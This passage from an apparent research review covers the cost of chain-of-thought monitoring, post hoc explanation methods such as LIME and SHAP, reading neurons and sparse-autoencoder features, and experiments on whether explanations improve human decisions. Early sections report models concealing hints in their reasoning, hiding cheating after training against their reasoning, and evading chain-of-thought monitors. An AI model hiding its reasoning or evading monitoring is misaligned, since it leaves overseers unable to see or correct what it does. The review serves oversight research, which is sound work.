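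so the more informative answer costs three times as much. These figures are invented. OpenAI marks the multiples for particular pairs of models on a chart and gives no typical value. If a developer would otherwise have spent the same extra compute on letting the large model reason for longer, choosing the small one also means giving up a little capability. OpenAI calls this a monitorability tax.

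Most of this extra compute is used after training, unlike the extra compute for a weight-sparse model, because the smaller model takes less compute to train. A developer can therefore limit it to work where monitoring matters. Users may also have to wait longer, which OpenAI's comparison leaves out. OpenAI trained each size only once, and the medium-sized model did not fit the trend well, so the exact trade-off is uncertain.

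Questioning the model afterwards takes less compute, because it is only done when somebody wants to investigate. OpenAI's researchers asked follow-up questions, such as whether the model had used a hint, and gave the monitor the new chain of thought along with the original. This helped most when the original reasoning was short. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw the model's reply without the reasoning behind it. OpenAI later released many of its tests and added results to the safety reports it publishes with its models, up to GPT-5.4 Thinking.

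### Models that need less text

In late 2025, the reasoning of leading models was still mostly readable. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) used a language model to grade chains of thought for legibility and for coverage, meaning whether the text contained all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. Several leading models scored highly on both. Neither grade measures faithfulness, which is whether the model used the reasoning it wrote to reach its answer.

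The evidence became less favourable in 2026. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) cites reports that the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is substantially less informative than that of earlier models, and that it can solve complex problems with no written reasoning at all. One explanation is that more capable models need to write less. Another, which is speculative, is that GPT-6 Astra is a looped model, which passes its internal state through the same layers several times before producing each token.

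Wang and colleagues tested whether looping makes reasoning less informative, using small open models. They gave the model a hint and calculated

score = (share of correct answers where the reasoning credits the hint) / (minimum share of correct answers due to the hint)

with a maximum of 1. If a model answers correctly 40 percent of the time without the hint and 80 percent with it, at least half of its correct answers in the second case are due to the hint. If its reasoning credits the hint in 30 percent of them, the score is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. This is a limited test of faithfulness, since it asks whether the text mentions one thing that is known to have affected the answer.

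When a model with 1.4 billion weights was told to conceal the hint, doubling the number of loops from four to eight lowered its score from 77.9 to 41.8 percent on logic questions and from 40.8 to 23.6 percent on science questions. Its accuracy hardly changed on most tasks, so the drop was not just a result of the model failing at the tasks. But on five of the eight tasks, the score stayed roughly the same, and looped models were not consistently less informative than ordinary models of similar size or depth. Looping may therefore contribute to the problem on some tasks, but these results give little reason to think it explains the problem in GPT-6 Astra.

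Some experimental models reason in continuous internal states, which are lists of numbers that they never turn into words. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) notes that this limits what people can see even if nobody trains the model to hide anything, and suggests that hybrid designs might keep part of the reasoning visible. With continuous reasoning, developers might no longer get readable text as a by-product of higher accuracy.

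*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports cases in which a model needed its written reasoning to reach the answer, but the text left out a key influence on the answer. Similarly, a student may need paper for a long calculation and still not write down that she copied the first line from a neighbour. Reasoning that a model cannot do without is therefore not always informative.

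Training directly against unwanted reasoning can make a model less likely to disclose cheating. In a small Google training run, penalising what the model wrote raised the share of its cheating that it didn't mention from 11.2 to 36.4 percent, according to the company's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

Hiding their reasoning may still make models perform worse on hard tasks. The blogger thezvi writes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of the same safety report, that the model's reasoning is readable by default and that the model can often evade monitoring, but that evasion lowers its performance on hard tasks. For that model, at least, some of the most useful reasoning still has to appear in the text.

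## Explaining an opaque model after it is trained

The approaches discussed so far change how developers build or train a model, and most of them reduce its capability somewhat. Post hoc explanation doesn't change the model, so it doesn't reduce its accuracy, but the explanation may not be faithful to how the model reached its output.

Two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, rely only on how a model's outputs vary with its inputs. Other methods use a neural network's internal activity, which lets researchers measure how much an explanation misses.

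### Fitting a simple model around one applicant

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", explains one prediction at a time. For a refused loan, the program works like this:

1. It makes many copies of the application and changes a few facts in each.
2. It runs the copies through the network and records the predicted risks.
3. It gives more weight to copies that closely resemble the original.
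4. It fits a simple model, such as a short weighted sum, to the weighted results.

If f is the network, g the simple model and z an altered copy, LIME minimises

Σ closeness(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + (penalty for the size of g)

The imitation scorecard described at the start of this report had to match the network for all applicants. LIME's simple model only has to match it for applicants similar to this one, which is much easier.

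Suppose a bank's model has two yes-or-no inputs, late payments and heavy debts. It predicts a 50 percent risk of default for people with both problems and 10 percent for everyone else. An applicant has both. If LIME uses only copies of her record that differ in at most one input, it finds that removing either problem lowers her predicted risk by 40 points. This is correct, and she can act on it. But LIME's weighted sum predicts a risk of 50 − 40 − 40 = −30 percent for someone with neither problem, which is impossible.

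The explanation therefore holds only within the neighbourhood that LIME used. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a well-understood weakness of local methods. An applicant planning a bigger change than the copies covered can't rely on the explanation.

### Dividing a prediction among the inputs

SHAP uses a formula that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings among its members. The inputs are the team, and the earnings are the difference between the applicant's predicted risk and a baseline. With p inputs, the Shapley value of input j is

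φ_j = Σ [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out j. To calculate v(S), the program gives the inputs in S the applicant's own values, takes the others from the baseline, and averages the model's predictions. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when j joins the set. The first bracket is a weight that makes every order of adding the inputs count equally.

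Two inputs can join in only two orders. Take a person with neither problem, whose risk is 10 percent, as the baseline. If late payments join first, the risk stays at 10 percent, so they add nothing. If they join after heavy debts, the risk goes from 10 to 50 percent, so they add 40 points. Their Shapley value is

½ × (10 − 10) + ½ × (50 − 10) = 20

Heavy debts also get 20, and the two values add up to the 40 points between the baseline and the applicant.

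Two other models would give her exactly the same explanation:

| Model | Risk with neither | With one problem | With both | Shapley value of each | Fall in risk if she fixes one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both problems needed | 10% | 10% | 50% | 20 | 40 points |
| Each problem adds | 10% | 30% | 50% | 20 | 20 points |
| Either problem is enough | 10% | 50% | 50% | 20 | None |

An applicant who reads "late payments: 20 points" would probably assume that the bank uses the second model. If it uses the third, she could clear up her late payments and find her risk unchanged. SHAP's arithmetic is correct, but a single number per input can't show how the inputs combine.

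The Shapley values give a complete account of the second model, as they do for any additive model without pair terms, because the points for one input never depend on another. SHAP is therefore most reliable where people need it least, since they can read such a model's curves directly.

A natural fix is to give points to groups of inputs, such as "late payments and heavy debts together". *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single inputs fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and that attributions to groups can succeed. Someone still has to find the right groups. SHAP already has to consider about 8.4 million sets for the 23 inputs of the FICO data, so programs usually estimate its values instead of calculating them in full.

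### A proof about SHAP and similar methods

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem covers every method with two properties. A method is complete if its values add up to the gap between the prediction and the baseline average:

Σ φ_j = f(x) − (average of f over the baseline)

An attribution method is complete if the values it assigns to the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of one-input functions, each input's value depends only on that input's function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks. Much of the appeal of these methods comes from the two properties, which seem to guarantee that credit for the output is divided fairly among the inputs.

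The theorem concerns how a model's prediction responds to small changes in one case, such as whether the predicted risk would rise or fall if the applicant's debts grew slightly. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently flexible models, no rule for answering such questions from the attribution alone is guaranteed to beat random guessing.

For example, suppose a model predicts an applicant's risk from debt alone. The baseline is an applicant with no debts and a 10 percent risk, and a real applicant owes $20,000 and has a 30 percent risk. Completeness requires the attribution for debt to be +20. If the risk rises steadily from $0 to $20,000, paying off $1,000 would lower it. If the risk peaks at 40 percent around $15,000 and then falls, paying off $1,000 would raise it. A neural network can represent either curve, and the attribution is +20 for both.

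The result does not apply to LIME or to linear models, which most methods describe correctly. It assumes that inputs can take more than a few values and that the baseline includes cases unlike the one in question. The guarantee it rules out is also strict, because the rule would have to work for every model the class can represent, including contrived ones. A network trained on real loans might have smoother curves. However, Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures beyond contrived cases, both on average across randomly chosen polynomial models and in tests on eight standard datasets of tables and images.

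People have relied on the kind of inference that the theorem undermines. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical-trial study that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patient survival. In general, an input with a Shapley value of zero can still greatly affect the output.

Their alternative is to decide on the exact question and then run the model many times. To find out whether a network relies on a watermark in the corner of X-rays, a developer can add and remove the watermark on many images and compare the predictions. This takes more runs, but it tests the actual model, as the bank in the earlier example did when it reran an application with $1,000 less debt.

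### When explanations disagree

In the table above, a narrow LIME fit would give each problem 40 points in the first model and none in the third, while SHAP gives 20 in both. Both methods are correct, because LIME estimates the effect of a small change while SHAP divides up the difference between the prediction and a baseline. A user who sees only two conflicting lists of reasons has no obvious way to choose between them.

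*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84 percent of the data scientists interviewed had encountered conflicting explanations in their day-to-day work. This figure does not measure how often any two methods conflict.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the network so that different explanation methods agree about it. This gives up the main attraction of explaining a model afterwards, which is that its training does not have to change. Even when two methods agree, both can be misleading.

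### Whether a partial explanation is good enough

Rudin objects that a completely faithful explanation would make the original model unnecessary. This objection would apply even to much better methods. Any explanation that isn't completely faithful is sometimes wrong, and a user who doesn't know when it is wrong has reason to doubt it every time.

But an explanation can serve a narrower purpose than replacing the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* treats explanations as signals to use alongside other ways of debugging and checking a model. A developer who finds that the watermark changes the diagnosis knows enough to keep the network out of a hospital, even though the finding reveals almost nothing about how it recognises disease.

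Such checks are much better at finding faults than at ruling them out. If the watermark turns out not to matter, the network may be relying on the brand of the scanner instead. The pneumonia researchers of the 1990s rejected their neural networks because of this problem. So the reply to Rudin works well for a developer who is looking for faults and can test each suspicion, and poorly for a defendant who is entitled to the real reasons for a decision. (The next section covers what happens when people use explanations to make decisions.)

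### Rewriting a network's activity as features

As a language model processes text, each layer passes on a long list of numbers, called activations. Sparse autoencoders, which De Santis and colleagues used to extract concepts from image classifiers, rewrite these lists in a form that people may be able to read. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used the following version at OpenAI:

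z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here x is the list of activations and b is a fixed offset. The table W_enc gives every feature a score, and TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. W_dec holds a list of numbers for each feature. Multiplying each active feature's list by its score and adding the results produces x̂, a reconstruction of x. Training minimizes the squared difference between x and x̂.

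For example, suppose x is (2.1, 1.0, 1.9) and b is zero. If the feature for legal language is (1, 0, 1) and the one for French is (0, 1, 0), then twice the first plus the second gives (2, 1, 2). A reader can describe the state as "legal, and somewhat French". That description leaves out the remainder, (0.1, 0, −0.1), which may contain something the model uses.

Researchers can measure how much the features leave out by replacing the original activations with the reconstructed ones and running the rest of the model. Gao and colleagues did this with a 16-million-feature autoencoder trained on activations from one layer of GPT-4. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 percent as much compute.

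The same autoencoder scores 98.2 percent on a more common measure, which compares the damage from the replacement with the damage from setting all the activations to zero. Even a poor reconstruction scores well on this measure, because setting a whole layer's activations to zero completely ruins the predictions.

Running the rewritten GPT-4 in place of the original would mean a large loss of capability, and recovering it would take roughly ten times the training compute. But users can keep the original while researchers study the reconstruction, so the 10 percent figure is better read as a measure of how faithfully the reconstruction captures the original. The features missed much of what makes GPT-4 better than a model trained with far less compute.

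The figure also covers only one layer. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually cut a model's effective compute to less than a tenth or a hundredth of the original. He added that tracing circuits would require several autoencoders at once, which might reduce it further. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda replied that it is hard to convert the damage into compute reliably, because researchers rarely know the right curve for a given model.

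A larger autoencoder reconstructs a language model's activations more accurately, but larger language models need larger autoencoders to reach the same accuracy. Even a perfect reconstruction would not guarantee understanding, because an autoencoder with unlimited features could reconstruct every possible state by giving each its own feature, without explaining any of them.

People can also misname features. Gao and colleagues describe one that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An automated scoring method gave a high mark to an explanation that covered every use of "stop", because it rewarded including the right cases much more than it penalised including wrong ones.

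### Reading the neurons directly

Researchers turned to autoencoders because they thought single neurons mixed unrelated concepts. If they were wrong, they may not need to rewrite the activations. Arora and colleagues had already used ordinary neurons to trace circuits in language models. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went much further, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the best-known evidence for mixing.

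One example is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata helped publish it in 2020 as a case of unrelated concepts sharing a neuron, but now thinks it detects a V shape. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, it also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes suppress it.

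Other neurons seem to have developed by association. One language-model neuron started by detecting "iy", came to detect "diy", and ended up detecting "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the final list of examples might think they had nothing in common.

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimated that about 90 percent of neurons have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. These shares depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job.

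Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with newer design features that help deep layers learn, keeping the network size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100 percent. This is a stronger version of Olah's observation that InceptionV1 was clearer than the weaker AlexNet, because the model became readable as a side effect of changes engineers had made to improve learning.

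Several reports compare the 90 percent with the 1.7 percent of neurons that Cammarata's team at OpenAI could interpret in 2023. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi points out that the two figures are not directly comparable because the earlier one is for GPT-2 XL, a much older model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer comparison. When Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools, about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons seemed to have one main meaning. Since the model was the same, most of the change must come from better tools and different standards of judgement.

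Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected to those standards. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Nanda found the definition of a single meaning too loose and called the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Nanda also worries that a neuron with a clear meaning could play an unexpected role when active alongside others. This is the same problem as in the two-input bank model, but with many more inputs.

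*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, supports part of Cammarata's case with a different test. It examines what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model makes the word "John" more likely in response to questions about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and about the Gospels (John, the author of the fourth). Judged only by what activates it, the neuron seems to respond to a random mixture of topics. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases. Facts were still spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

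Goodfire published its technical evidence in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that divides most of its neurons into groups called experts and uses only some of the groups for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of the active experts' neurons to zero raised the loss by only 2.9 percent. Based on how loss fell with compute in Guide Labs' opaque models, that increase is very roughly equivalent to training with 60 percent of the compute. The equivalent figure for the GPT-4 autoencoder is 10 percent, but the two tests are quite different, since the neuron test left attention and a group of always-active neurons untouched.

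AI agents then wrote short descriptions of the neurons. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This test is easy, because a description as broad as "stop" would also pass for the "don't stop" feature. In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description. This repaired 73 percent of the damage that such a test could repair after the neuron was removed.

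Even if each neuron is readable, a model may use too many of them for a person to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and counted how many neurons each needed per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At one minute per neuron, a person would need more than two years of full-time work to read the neurons behind a single token of the largest model's output.

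If the findings about neurons hold up, developers could understand a model's parts at considerably lower cost, because they could describe the neurons in existing models instead of training weight-sparse ones. They would still have to work out how hundreds of thousands of neurons act together.

### A candidate biomarker for Alzheimer's disease

Some people want to understand a model because it may have learned something they don't know. Prima Mente, a neuroscience AI company, built Pleiades, a model with 7 billion weights that processes DNA and methylation, the chemical marks attached to DNA. A classifier built on Pleiades can use the loose DNA fragments in a blood sample to predict whether a person has Alzheimer's disease. The trade publication GEN reports an 89 percent success rate in detecting early-stage Alzheimer's and Parkinson's.

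Prima Mente needed more than the prediction. According to a Goodfire page for customers, the company wanted to confirm particular biomarkers by experiment and move towards approval by the US Food and Drug Administration, but its model could have been using any of a huge number of signals.

*Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how Goodfire's researchers examined the model in 2026. They first trained small classifiers to see what information they could recover from Pleiades' internal state. Methylation and fragment length were easy to recover, and a fragment's place in the genome was harder. This showed what information was present but not whether the Alzheimer's classifier used it, so they trained a sparse autoencoder and traced which features affected the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all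 nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

This was surprising because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation. Fragment length reflects how cells wind their DNA around protein spools. A fragment of about 167 base pairs (the "letters" of DNA) matches the length wound around one spool plus a short connecting piece. Researchers already use fragment lengths to look for cancer, but Goodfire found no systematic work using them to detect Alzheimer's.

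To test the idea, the researchers set Pleiades aside and built a logistic regression. They calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate inputs. They then repeated the selection on 100 random resamplings of the training data, from 81 people at Oxford, and kept the 11 inputs that appeared at least 90 percent of the time. They trained similar classifiers on other signals and tested them all on 25 people from a separate group:

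| Inputs | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Type of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length did better than guessing, but the intervals are too wide to show that it beats methylation. The combined classifier scored 0.51 on a Parkinson's dataset, about the same as guessing, so the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's. These figures can't be compared with the 89 percent GEN reports, which measures something else, so we don't know how much accuracy the simple model loses.

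The partial explanation was enough here. The autoencoder surely missed some of what Pleiades computes, but the researchers needed only a suggestion they could test on people, and a bad suggestion would have resulted in only one failed test. The method also led them from an opaque model to one with 11 inputs that a doctor could inspect. Fragment length was already in use for cancer, so a researcher could have tried it without Pleiades, but would have had many other signals to try as well.

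Goodfire calls the work an early proof of concept. Fragment length could reflect the disease itself, or correlate with something else about the patients or with how laboratories handled their blood. Tests on larger groups are under way, and laboratory experiments are still needed to investigate the biological mechanism.

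## Whether people make better decisions with understandable models

A hospital or bank that pays for an understandable model usually expects its staff to make better decisions with it. Nearly all the accuracy figures in earlier sections are for models working alone, so they don't measure whether people decide better. Researchers have tested this directly by giving people a model's predictions with and without showing them how the model works. In most of these experiments, the predictions improved people's decisions, but seeing how the model worked added little or no further improvement.

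### Understanding, trust, reliance and decisions

Suppose a loan officer uses a model that predicts whether applicants will repay. Researchers could measure four different things about her:

| Outcome | Typical measure |
|---|---|
| Understanding | Whether she can predict the model's output |
| Trust | How much confidence in the model she reports |
| Appropriate reliance | Whether she follows the model when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong |
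| Decision quality | How often her final decisions are right |

Let p be the share of applicants the model gets right. She follows it on a share a of those cases, and on a share b of the cases it gets wrong. On a yes-or-no question, overruling a wrong model gives the right answer, so her accuracy is

p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

If p is 0.8, a is 0.8 and b is 0.5, she is right 0.64 + 0.10 = 74 percent of the time. If an explanation makes her trust the model more, so that a rises to 0.85 and b to 0.7, her accuracy is 0.68 + 0.06, which is still 74 percent. An explanation that helped her spot mistakes might instead raise a to 0.85 and lower b to 0.3, and she would then be right 82 percent of the time. The model alone is right 80 percent of the time, so she would do better to copy it in the first two cases but not in the third.

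### Pricing apartments with a visible model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments in which 3,800 online workers estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for. Participants saw eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and distance from the subway, along with a price predicted by a linear regression. One version of the model used all eight facts. The other used only floor area and the number of bathrooms, adding $1,000 for each square foot and $350,000 for each bathroom. Some participants could see the model's weights, and others saw only its prediction.

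The researchers chose apartments for which both versions of the model predicted the same rounded price, except for one unusual apartment at the end. Differences in how people behaved therefore came from how the model looked rather than its accuracy.

The first experiment randomly assigned 1,250 people to one of these four versions or to a fifth group with no model. Participants practised on 10 apartments and then priced 12 more. For each of these 12, those with a model guessed its prediction, saw the prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

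People who could see the two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions. They also reported slightly more confidence in their model than people given the hidden eight-input model did, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they didn't follow its predictions more closely. All four groups with a model priced ordinary apartments better than the group without one, but all four would have done better, on average, by copying the model's predictions.

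The last two apartments had strange layouts. One, which the researchers made up, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it adds $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms however few bedrooms there are. People who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The other was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who could see the weights also made larger errors here than people with a hidden model, and people with no model made the smallest errors.

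A second experiment, with 750 people and apartment prices cut to a tenth, gave much the same results. In both experiments, people who saw all eight weights did worse than the other groups given a model, both at guessing its predictions and at pricing ordinary apartments. Even eight visible weights can apparently be too much to take in. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) found a similar pattern among 1,000 people working through models that researchers usually consider interpretable. The more operations a model needed, the less accurately people could follow it.

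### Why the visible weights hid the mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two reasons. One is information overload, in which a screen full of weights distracts people from the apartment itself. The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already seen. In the first two experiments, participants gave their final estimate while their own guess of the model's prediction was still on the screen. Those who understood the two-input model correctly guessed that it would predict a very high price. Those who couldn't see the weights seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed a lower price than it predicted. Anchoring on that lower number may have brought their final estimate closer to a sensible price.

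In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants priced all 12 apartments before they met the model. The researchers then measured how far each person moved towards its prediction:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million gives the advice a weight of 0.5. People gave the visible two-input model no more weight than the hidden eight-input one. But this time, people who could see the model's internal weights corrected its large mistakes as well as everyone else did, perhaps because pricing each apartment first had made them look at it.

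The fourth experiment had 800 participants and used only the two-input model. Participants didn't have to guess the model's predictions, but those who could see its weights still corrected its mistakes less than those who couldn't. Anchoring on their own guesses therefore can't be the whole explanation. Half the participants also saw a message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. With the message, the difference between visible and hidden models essentially disappeared, as one would expect if the weights had distracted people from the layout.

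A company could add such a warning cheaply, or ask staff for their own estimates before showing them the model's. The researchers also suggest hiding the model's workings until a user asks for them, though they did not test this.

These participants were members of the public who earned a flat fee of between $1.00 and $2.50 regardless of how well they did. Professionals with more at stake might study the weights more carefully. The visible weights were useful to the researchers, who used the weight on bathrooms to design an apartment that the model would misprice. Caruana and colleagues similarly found the asthma error by examining a model before anyone used it on patients. The apartment experiments are evidence against a different use, which is showing a model's workings to someone who is deciding one case after another.

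### A test with teachers and estate agents

Even the hidden model in the apartment experiments was simple. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compared models that researchers usually call interpretable with a random forest, in two studies of 168 people each who worked in relevant fields. In one, the participants came from American schools, and the model predicted which Portuguese students would fail their final year, so that a school could offer them tutoring. In the other, they came from the property business, and the model predicted which houses near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide which to inspect.

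Each participant used one interpretable model and one opaque one. The interpretable models were a decision tree, shown as a diagram, and a linear regression, shown as a formula. The opaque model was a random forest, shown with or without a SHAP chart for the case at hand. Participants predicted the model's output for one student or house, then named the input that affected its output most overall.

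The interpretable models as a group did not differ significantly from the opaque ones on either task. People predicted the output best with the random forest, without SHAP in the school study and with it in the housing study. They also found the interpretable models more confusing. When Bell and colleagues asked for the most important input in the decision tree, people often picked the one at the top of the diagram, whether or not it was correct.

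This evidence is weaker than it may seem. Each person answered only one question of each kind per model, so the measurements are coarse. Some participants also mistakenly thought the question about the most important input referred to the particular student or house. And everyone, including the people with the random forest, saw a ranking of how much each input mattered overall. This gave users of the "opaque" model a short summary of its behaviour, which may have been easier to use than a formula. The results suggest that a short summary can serve some purposes as well as the full workings, but the studies measured only understanding and did not ask participants to decide which students to tutor or which houses to inspect.

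The same paper adds a little evidence on accuracy. The best opaque and interpretable models were within about one percentage point of each other in both studies. But assessors could inspect only a quarter of the houses, so how often the model was right about the houses it ranked highest mattered most. On that measure, XGBoost scored 85 percent and the best interpretable model 78 percent.

### Reading brain recordings with stored examples

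A trial with medical staff had a much more encouraging result. Intensive-care units use EEGs, which record the brain's electrical activity, to look for seizures and seizure-like patterns that can also harm patients. Even experts often disagree about these patterns. Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*, built a prototype network that compares a recording with 45 stored ones and sorts it into one of six categories. The trial later appeared in the journal *NEJM AI*.

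Eight people completed the trial, including a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors from fields such as neurology and dermatology. None was an expert in reading EEGs. Each classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once alone and once with the model's help. With help, their average accuracy rose from 47 to 71 percent. All eight improved, by 11 to 39 percentage points, but they also took longer, at 32 seconds per recording instead of 25.

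Practice doesn't explain the improvement. Three of the eight had the model's help in the first session and worked alone in the second, so practice should have helped them more in the second. Those three still did 20 points better, on average, with the model.

The trial doesn't show whether the interpretable design contributed anything. With the model's help, readers saw both a similar stored recording and a bar chart of the model's predicted probabilities, and no group saw the bar chart alone. A reader who ignored the recording and picked the tallest bar would also have improved, as long as the model was right more than 47 percent of the time. The few published comments favour the bar chart, if anything. One reader said the probabilities were useful, and another thought the model was worst at finding comparable recordings.

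Barnett and colleagues also report that their network did better than the opaque one they built it from, with an average AUC of 0.91 compared with 0.89. But the opaque network was made for 10-second recordings, and theirs used 50 seconds. When they randomly resampled the patients to see how stable the result was, their network had the higher AUC in only 77 percent of the samples. It seems safer to conclude that the interpretable design didn't reduce accuracy here than that it improved it.

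### Adding the explanation separately

Researchers can separate the effect of a model's prediction from the effect of its explanation by showing people the prediction first and the explanation later, or by giving the explanation to only some of them.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then its explanation. Their accuracy rose substantially, to 49.8 percent, after they saw the answer. It was 48.8 percent after the explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer, from 3.66 to 3.61, but rose to 3.81 after the explanation. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76 percent of the time, so most of them would have done far better by accepting all its answers.

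*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared people who saw only a prediction with people who also read a language model's explanation of it. The explanations made people rely on the predictions more but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. People who saw only the prediction could tell to some extent when to doubt it, as they followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones. The explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on correct ones.

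By the formula above, the explanations may still have helped. If a model is right 80 percent of the time and people follow it 5 percentage points more often whether it is right or wrong, their accuracy rises by 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3 points, which an experiment could miss. But people could get the same gain without reading the explanations, by deferring to the model more often. Persuasive explanations also left fewer people able to outperform the AI.

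Expertise doesn't seem to make much difference. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalysed data from expert dermatologists and found that adding explanations to the AI's advice did not make the dermatologists more accurate. Collecting the human and AI judgements independently and then combining them raised accuracy by 3 percentage points.

Eye tracking suggests one reason why explanations do so little to improve decisions. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants decided whether to accept an AI's suggested changes to a shift plan. They welcomed explanations, but the explanations did not significantly change how many suggestions they accepted or how confident they felt. When an explanation was on the screen, participants looked more at it and less at the shift plan. They seem to have read the explanation instead of checking the plan, as people in the apartment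 experiments may have looked at the weights instead of the layout.

Rudin could object that several of these experiments tested post hoc explanations, which she advises against. That objection is fair for the experiments with language models, whose explanations may have had little to do with how the AI reached its prediction. It doesn't apply to the apartment experiments, where participants saw the model itself and still made no better decisions.

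### More trust in a chatbot, but the same design

In a similar experiment, described in *Neural Transparency*, MIT researchers Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) asked 80 people to create an emotional support chatbot by writing instructions for it. Before chatting with it, 42 of them saw a chart, based on the language model's internals, that predicted how strongly the chatbot would show traits such as empathy, honesty and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

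The chart came from the model's internal activity. To measure empathy, the researchers had a small Llama model answer questions under instructions to be caring and under instructions to be cold. They averaged the activity in each case and subtracted the cold average from the caring one, which gave a list of numbers, b. If v is the model's activity after it has read a user's instructions, its empathy score is

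(v · b) / ‖b‖

which is high when the activity points in the same direction as b.

After ten minutes of chatting, people who had seen the chart rated their trust in the chatbot at 5.60 out of 7, and people who hadn't seen it rated theirs at 5.13. But the two groups had written about the same number of versions of their instructions, 1.64 and 1.58 on average. Their finished chatbots had similar traits, and both groups were equally confident that they could predict unintended behaviour.

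Even the effect on trust is uncertain. It only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.042), and it was one of several comparisons. Karny and colleagues also measured trust before anyone saw the chart, and the change from before to after did not differ significantly between the groups.

If the effect is real, it may not be good. Participants had expected their chatbots to be more honest and less sycophantic than the chart's scores showed, so an accurate chart should have lowered some people's trust. One participant did get a useful warning. The chart showed that the chatbot was not prioritizing honesty despite explicit instructions, and the chatbot then gave false information.

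The researchers point out that the task may have been too easy to show a benefit, since most sensible instructions produce an acceptable supportive chatbot. Ten minutes also left little time for revisions. The scores may also be unreliable for some traits. When the researchers tested them on instructions written to express each trait at five strengths, the scores tracked the intended strength well for empathy but poorly for making things up.

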